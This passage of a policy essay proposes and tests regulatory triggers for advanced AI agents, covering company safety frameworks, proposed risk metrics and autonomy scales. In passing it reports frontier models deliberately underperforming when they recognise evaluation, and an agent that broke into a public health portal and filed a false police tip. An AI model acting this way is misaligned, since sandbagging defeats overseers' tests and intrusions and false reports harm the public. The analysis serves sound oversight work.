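| California: also over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow |
| New York, from January 2027: the same two thresholds | The developer | Largely as in California |

California's law has two features that the EU's lacks. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's technology department must also recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, though the legislature can ignore the recommendation. The definitions may need updating soon, as Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will rise from a few in 2025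 to over 200 by 2030.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

The leading developers' own policies use a model's performance in tests for dangerous abilities, which is a more direct indicator than compute. The company that built the model runs or commissions these tests and decides what the results mean.

| Policy | Some of the abilities covered | What follows at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
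| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026) | Help with biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research | Stronger safeguards, with published reports on the remaining risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | At "High", adequate safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | As for OpenAI, plus harmful manipulation | A plan to reduce the risk, and a review of the safety case before release |

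These thresholds have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters against questions about weapons and tighter model security. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, treating it as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

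Both companies acted on a lower standard of proof than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. Their policies helped by committing them to apply safeguards unless they could show that a model was below the threshold, which made uncertainty a reason to act.

Google DeepMind adds an alert threshold below the level it considers critical. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for hacking. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but decided to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. This follows the pattern that worked best in banking, where an early and uncertain signal leads to a small step.

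A company can also rewrite its own trigger as it gets closer to having to act on it. Eight days before activating its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet, excluding theft by some employees with access to the systems that process the model. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had included commitments to pause. Mehta notes that version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced these with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The second version of OpenAI's policy dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks, and allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

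Some of these changes may have been sensible, because early thresholds were guesses and a pause by one company does little good if its competitors carry on. But no second authority had to agree to the changes. California's law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. They can still loosen a framework, but they must publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

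A capability threshold also does not measure how a model behaves. If a developer builds a powerful agent that keeps to its restrictions and a weaker one that often works around them, only the powerful one may cross the threshold, even though the weaker one could do more damage on the live internet. A trigger for agents should therefore depend on behaviour as well as capability.

Tests of a model's ability and behaviour are reliable only if the model acts as it normally would. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately underperformed when they recognised that they were being evaluated.

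### Mehta's three measures

Mehta proposes that safeguards for developers' internal models depend on a set of published measures, much as a bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets. Internal models are often more capable than those developers sell, and Mehta argues that purely internal tools remain largely outside formal regulation. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cautions that the EU AI Act may cover models that companies never release.

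The first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level found in the industry.

The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each group's hours, h, count for more if the group is independent of the developer (ι) and has deep access to the model (α):

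CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under adversarial prompts and on long tasks. Mehta describes it but gives no formula.

Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary research agent that about 400 of a company's staff use. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper figures, so a company that discloses less faces stricter treatment. Here they give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

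The agent also fails the requirement for testing, which in the top tier is 1,000 weighted hours.

| Testers | Hours | Independence (ι) | Access (α) | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent's robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it writing to the system that feeds production software, freeze its user base and tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

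The weights give the company a useful incentive to grant the national institute full access to its model. The company needs another 412 weighted hours, which would take its own team about 1,370 hours of work. With full access, the institute could supply them in 412.

The weights are also the main weakness of Mehta's proposal because, as Mehta acknowledges, nobody has calibrated them. If the company's own team had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and the agent would pass. No experiment has yet shown which figure is more accurate, so a company and a regulator could argue about it indefinitely.

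A subtler problem is that autonomy is measured against the industry's leader, so an agent can leave the top tier without becoming any safer. If a competitor released an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the research agent's upper estimate for autonomy would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, and its ECAR would drop to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the top tier. Mehta considers a scale that moves with the industry an advantage, but a fixed scale seems better for this purpose.

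The same problem affects the Capability Surge Index, which officials would use to judge when to tighten requirements for the whole industry. The index mainly tracks growth in the leading companies' combined ECAR. If all their agents became twice as autonomous at once, the autonomy scores would not change, and neither would that part of the index. Mehta also includes test results and benchmark trends, which might reveal such a jump. Officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose what to do. The same arrangement let bank regulators largely ignore the credit gap.

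Mehta accepts that AI lacks banking's accounting rules and lender of last resort, so precise-looking ratios could give false assurance. Mehta proposes testing the measures in a voluntary pilot before relying on them, which seems right. For now, the measures are better suited to deciding which models to inspect than to imposing the restrictions in the example.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can support regulation.

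The Mills Review uses a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) that classifies an agent by the role left to its user.

| The person's role | What the agent does, according to Feng and colleagues | Mills's example from finance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request while the person plans the work | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the person can take over | Compares savings products with the user |
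| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Builds a plan for switching provider |
| Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Decides everything; the person can watch or switch it off | Carries out approved actions and keeps a log |

The roles help explain how responsibility shifts, but they would make a poor legal threshold. Suppose a savings agent can move up to £5,000 a month without asking and needs permission for anything larger. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, its owner is an approver because the agent still stops for consequential actions. But the owner also fits Mills's description of an observer, someone who monitors a system acting "within boundaries set in advance". If the rules were stricter for observers, a company would naturally classify the owner as an approver.

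Feng and colleagues propose a test to determine an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at the observer level. If not, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches the required success rate. An independent body could use the result to certify the agent's highest permitted level, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

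The test's result depends on the success rate the evaluator requires. An agent that completes 60% of tasks alone and 85% with approvals is at the observer level if the requirement is 50%, and at the approver level if it is 80%. The test is also hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, because a more capable model will usually need less help and so get a higher level. They acknowledge the problem that a person who approves everything without reading it has the same formal role as one who checks carefully.

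Toh and Jain grade agents by what they can do instead of by the user's role. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a person's confirmation. At level 2, it carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it acts for extended periods with authority over things outside itself. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. Being at level 3 or 4 would move a system towards the strictest access rules, even if its abilities alone would not.

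This is closer to something an inspector could check, but it doesn't specify how long "extended periods" are. Level 4 also covers both a programming assistant that starts a second agent to run its tests and an agent that rents its own servers.

A regulator would have to define what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that no definition is widely accepted and that benchmarks measure particular skills instead of the qualities that make a system an agent. A trigger should therefore rely on facts about a system that don't depend on what its owner calls it.

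### What someone could measure

Mills writes that the regulatory significance of an agent depends on what it is allowed to do, how much it decides for itself and when a human must approve its actions. A company has some record of the agent's permissions and approval requirements, because it has to configure the agent's tools and approvals before the agent can run.

| Indicator | How well an outsider could check it | How a company might get around it |
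|---|---|---|
| Length of task in ability tests | Fairly well for short tasks, but METR's figures are unreliable above 16 hours | Choose favourable tests |
| Time the agent may act without approval | Well, from settings and logs | Add approvals that nobody reads |
| Permissions | Well, from the list of tools and by trying them | Describe a powerful tool as a limited one |
| Reach | Roughly, by counting the outside systems it can contact | Split one deployment into several |
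| The person's role | Poorly, because it needs judgement | Choose the most convenient description |

The best candidates for escalation triggers are an agent's running time, permissions and reach. A company can report all three before the agent runs, and they stay meaningful when a new model replaces an old one, although none measures danger directly. Each is a weak trigger on its own. An agent that spends 12 hours sorting files on its owner's computer needs no special attention, nor does one that looks up the weather on a public website. A long-running agent that can change things on many other people's computers probably does need special attention.

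### An example trigger for agents

A country could turn these three measures into a trigger like the one below, where the numbers are illustrative. The law would cover agents that act on computers in the country, wherever the company running them is based.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicators | How long the agent may act without a person approving a step; what its tools can do on other people's computers; how many outside organisations it can reach |
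| Threshold | All three of: more than one hour; the ability to send data, log in or run code; more than 100 organisations |
| Who measures | The company, from its settings and logs, which the regulator may inspect |
| Required steps | Register this type of agent, keep logs, and check them for intrusions. Report any confirmed intrusion to the owner of the system and the national cyber agency |
| Deadlines | Registration before the first run; log checks within 7 days of each run; reports within 72 hours of confirming an intrusion |
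| Compulsory rule review | After one intrusion into a public body or essential service, or three similar intrusions by two or more companies in 90 days. The regulator has 60 days to change the rules or publish its reasons for not doing so |
| Override | The regulator may exempt a type of agent in writing if the national AI testing institute agrees. The exemption lasts 90 days |
| Reset | A company leaves the register after 90 days without a qualifying agent. The regulator reviews the thresholds every year |

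The permissions test is based on what an agent's tools can technically do, not on its instructions. An agent that a company has told only to read web pages would still count if its tools also let it send files to a server.

If a rule review finds that the regulator lacks the necessary powers, the responsible minister would have another 60 days to propose legislation or explain why not. Without this step, the review could end with a recommendation that the government has no duty to answer, which is how the response to buy-now-pay-later credit stalled.

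### The trigger and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent would almost certainly have met the tests for permissions and reach when it broke into the Australian portal, because it was on the live internet and wrote a file to the server. It is less certain that the agent met the time test, because OpenAI has not said how long it could act without approval. An agent can do a lot of damage in under an hour, so a regulator could drop the time test for models without their usual safeguards.

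The reporting deadline would have helped only once OpenAI knew about the breach.

| Case | Days from the breach until OpenAI tells Services Australia |
|---|---|
| What happened | 83 |
| 72-hour deadline, with OpenAI discovering the breach on day 54 | 57 |
| Log check finds the breach within 7 days | 10 |
| OpenAI never discovers the breach | No report |

A successful log check shortens the wait by 73 days, while the deadline alone shortens it by 26. But OpenAI needed a retrospective review to find the breach, so a routine check might have missed it. If the check had a 50% chance of finding the breach, and OpenAI would otherwise have found it on day 54, the average wait would be about 34 days.

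The report would have gone to the national cyber agency as well as the system's owner, so it would not have depended on one public inbox. That could have saved much of the nine days the news took to reach the Prime Minister's office.

The compulsory review would have added less, because the government accepted its reviewers' recommendations 61 days after OpenAI's email, close to the 60 days the trigger allows. Headlines about a foreign company hacking a health portal had already forced the government to decide. A compulsory review matters more when an incident attracts little attention or a government would rather wait.

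The trigger would not have prevented the breach. A stricter version could borrow a control from Mehta's example and let unguarded agents send data only to sites on an approved list. But a researcher studying Australian medical spending might well have approved the Medicare statistics site, so the list would also have had to limit what the agent could do there, for instance by allowing it only to download published files.

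The trigger would also probably have missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anyone may fill in the tip form, so the agent did not break into anything. A broader definition of an incident could cover false statements to public authorities, but the next case would be a different kind of incident. A general duty to prevent and report serious harm would still be necessary for cases that nobody foresaw when the trigger was written.

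### Where it would fire needlessly

Many ordinary products would meet the threshold. A programming agent that works for three hours, downloads free software from hundreds of organisations and can upload its results would meet it on its first day of use. Registering it would cost little, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from a register with tens of thousands of similar entries. The law could require an agent's supplier to register it once for all its customers, which would shorten the register and spare small firms the work.

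The log checks would produce many more false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million qualifying tasks a week, and ten of them involve a real intrusion. An automatic check catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest.

| | Intrusion | No intrusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 1,000 | about 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 998,990 | about 998,992 |

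Fewer than 1% of the flagged runs are real intrusions. If a person takes ten minutes to review each one, the company needs about 168 hours of work a week, or between four and five full-time staff. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a start-up with the same number of tasks might not. The reporting duty should apply only after this review, because otherwise the cyber agency would receive a thousand false reports a week from one company. The seven-day limit has to include the review, or a company could avoid confirming an intrusion by leaving the flagged runs unread.

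Some confirmed intrusions would also be trivial, such as an agent guessing the address of an unpublished page and reading it. If the page belonged to a public body, the regulator would still have to conduct a rule review. It could publish a short explanation and leave the rules unchanged, or cover several similar cases in one review. This would be manageable a few times a year. If it happened every week, officials would end up copying out the same explanation each time, and the annual review of the thresholds would need to tighten the definition of what counts.
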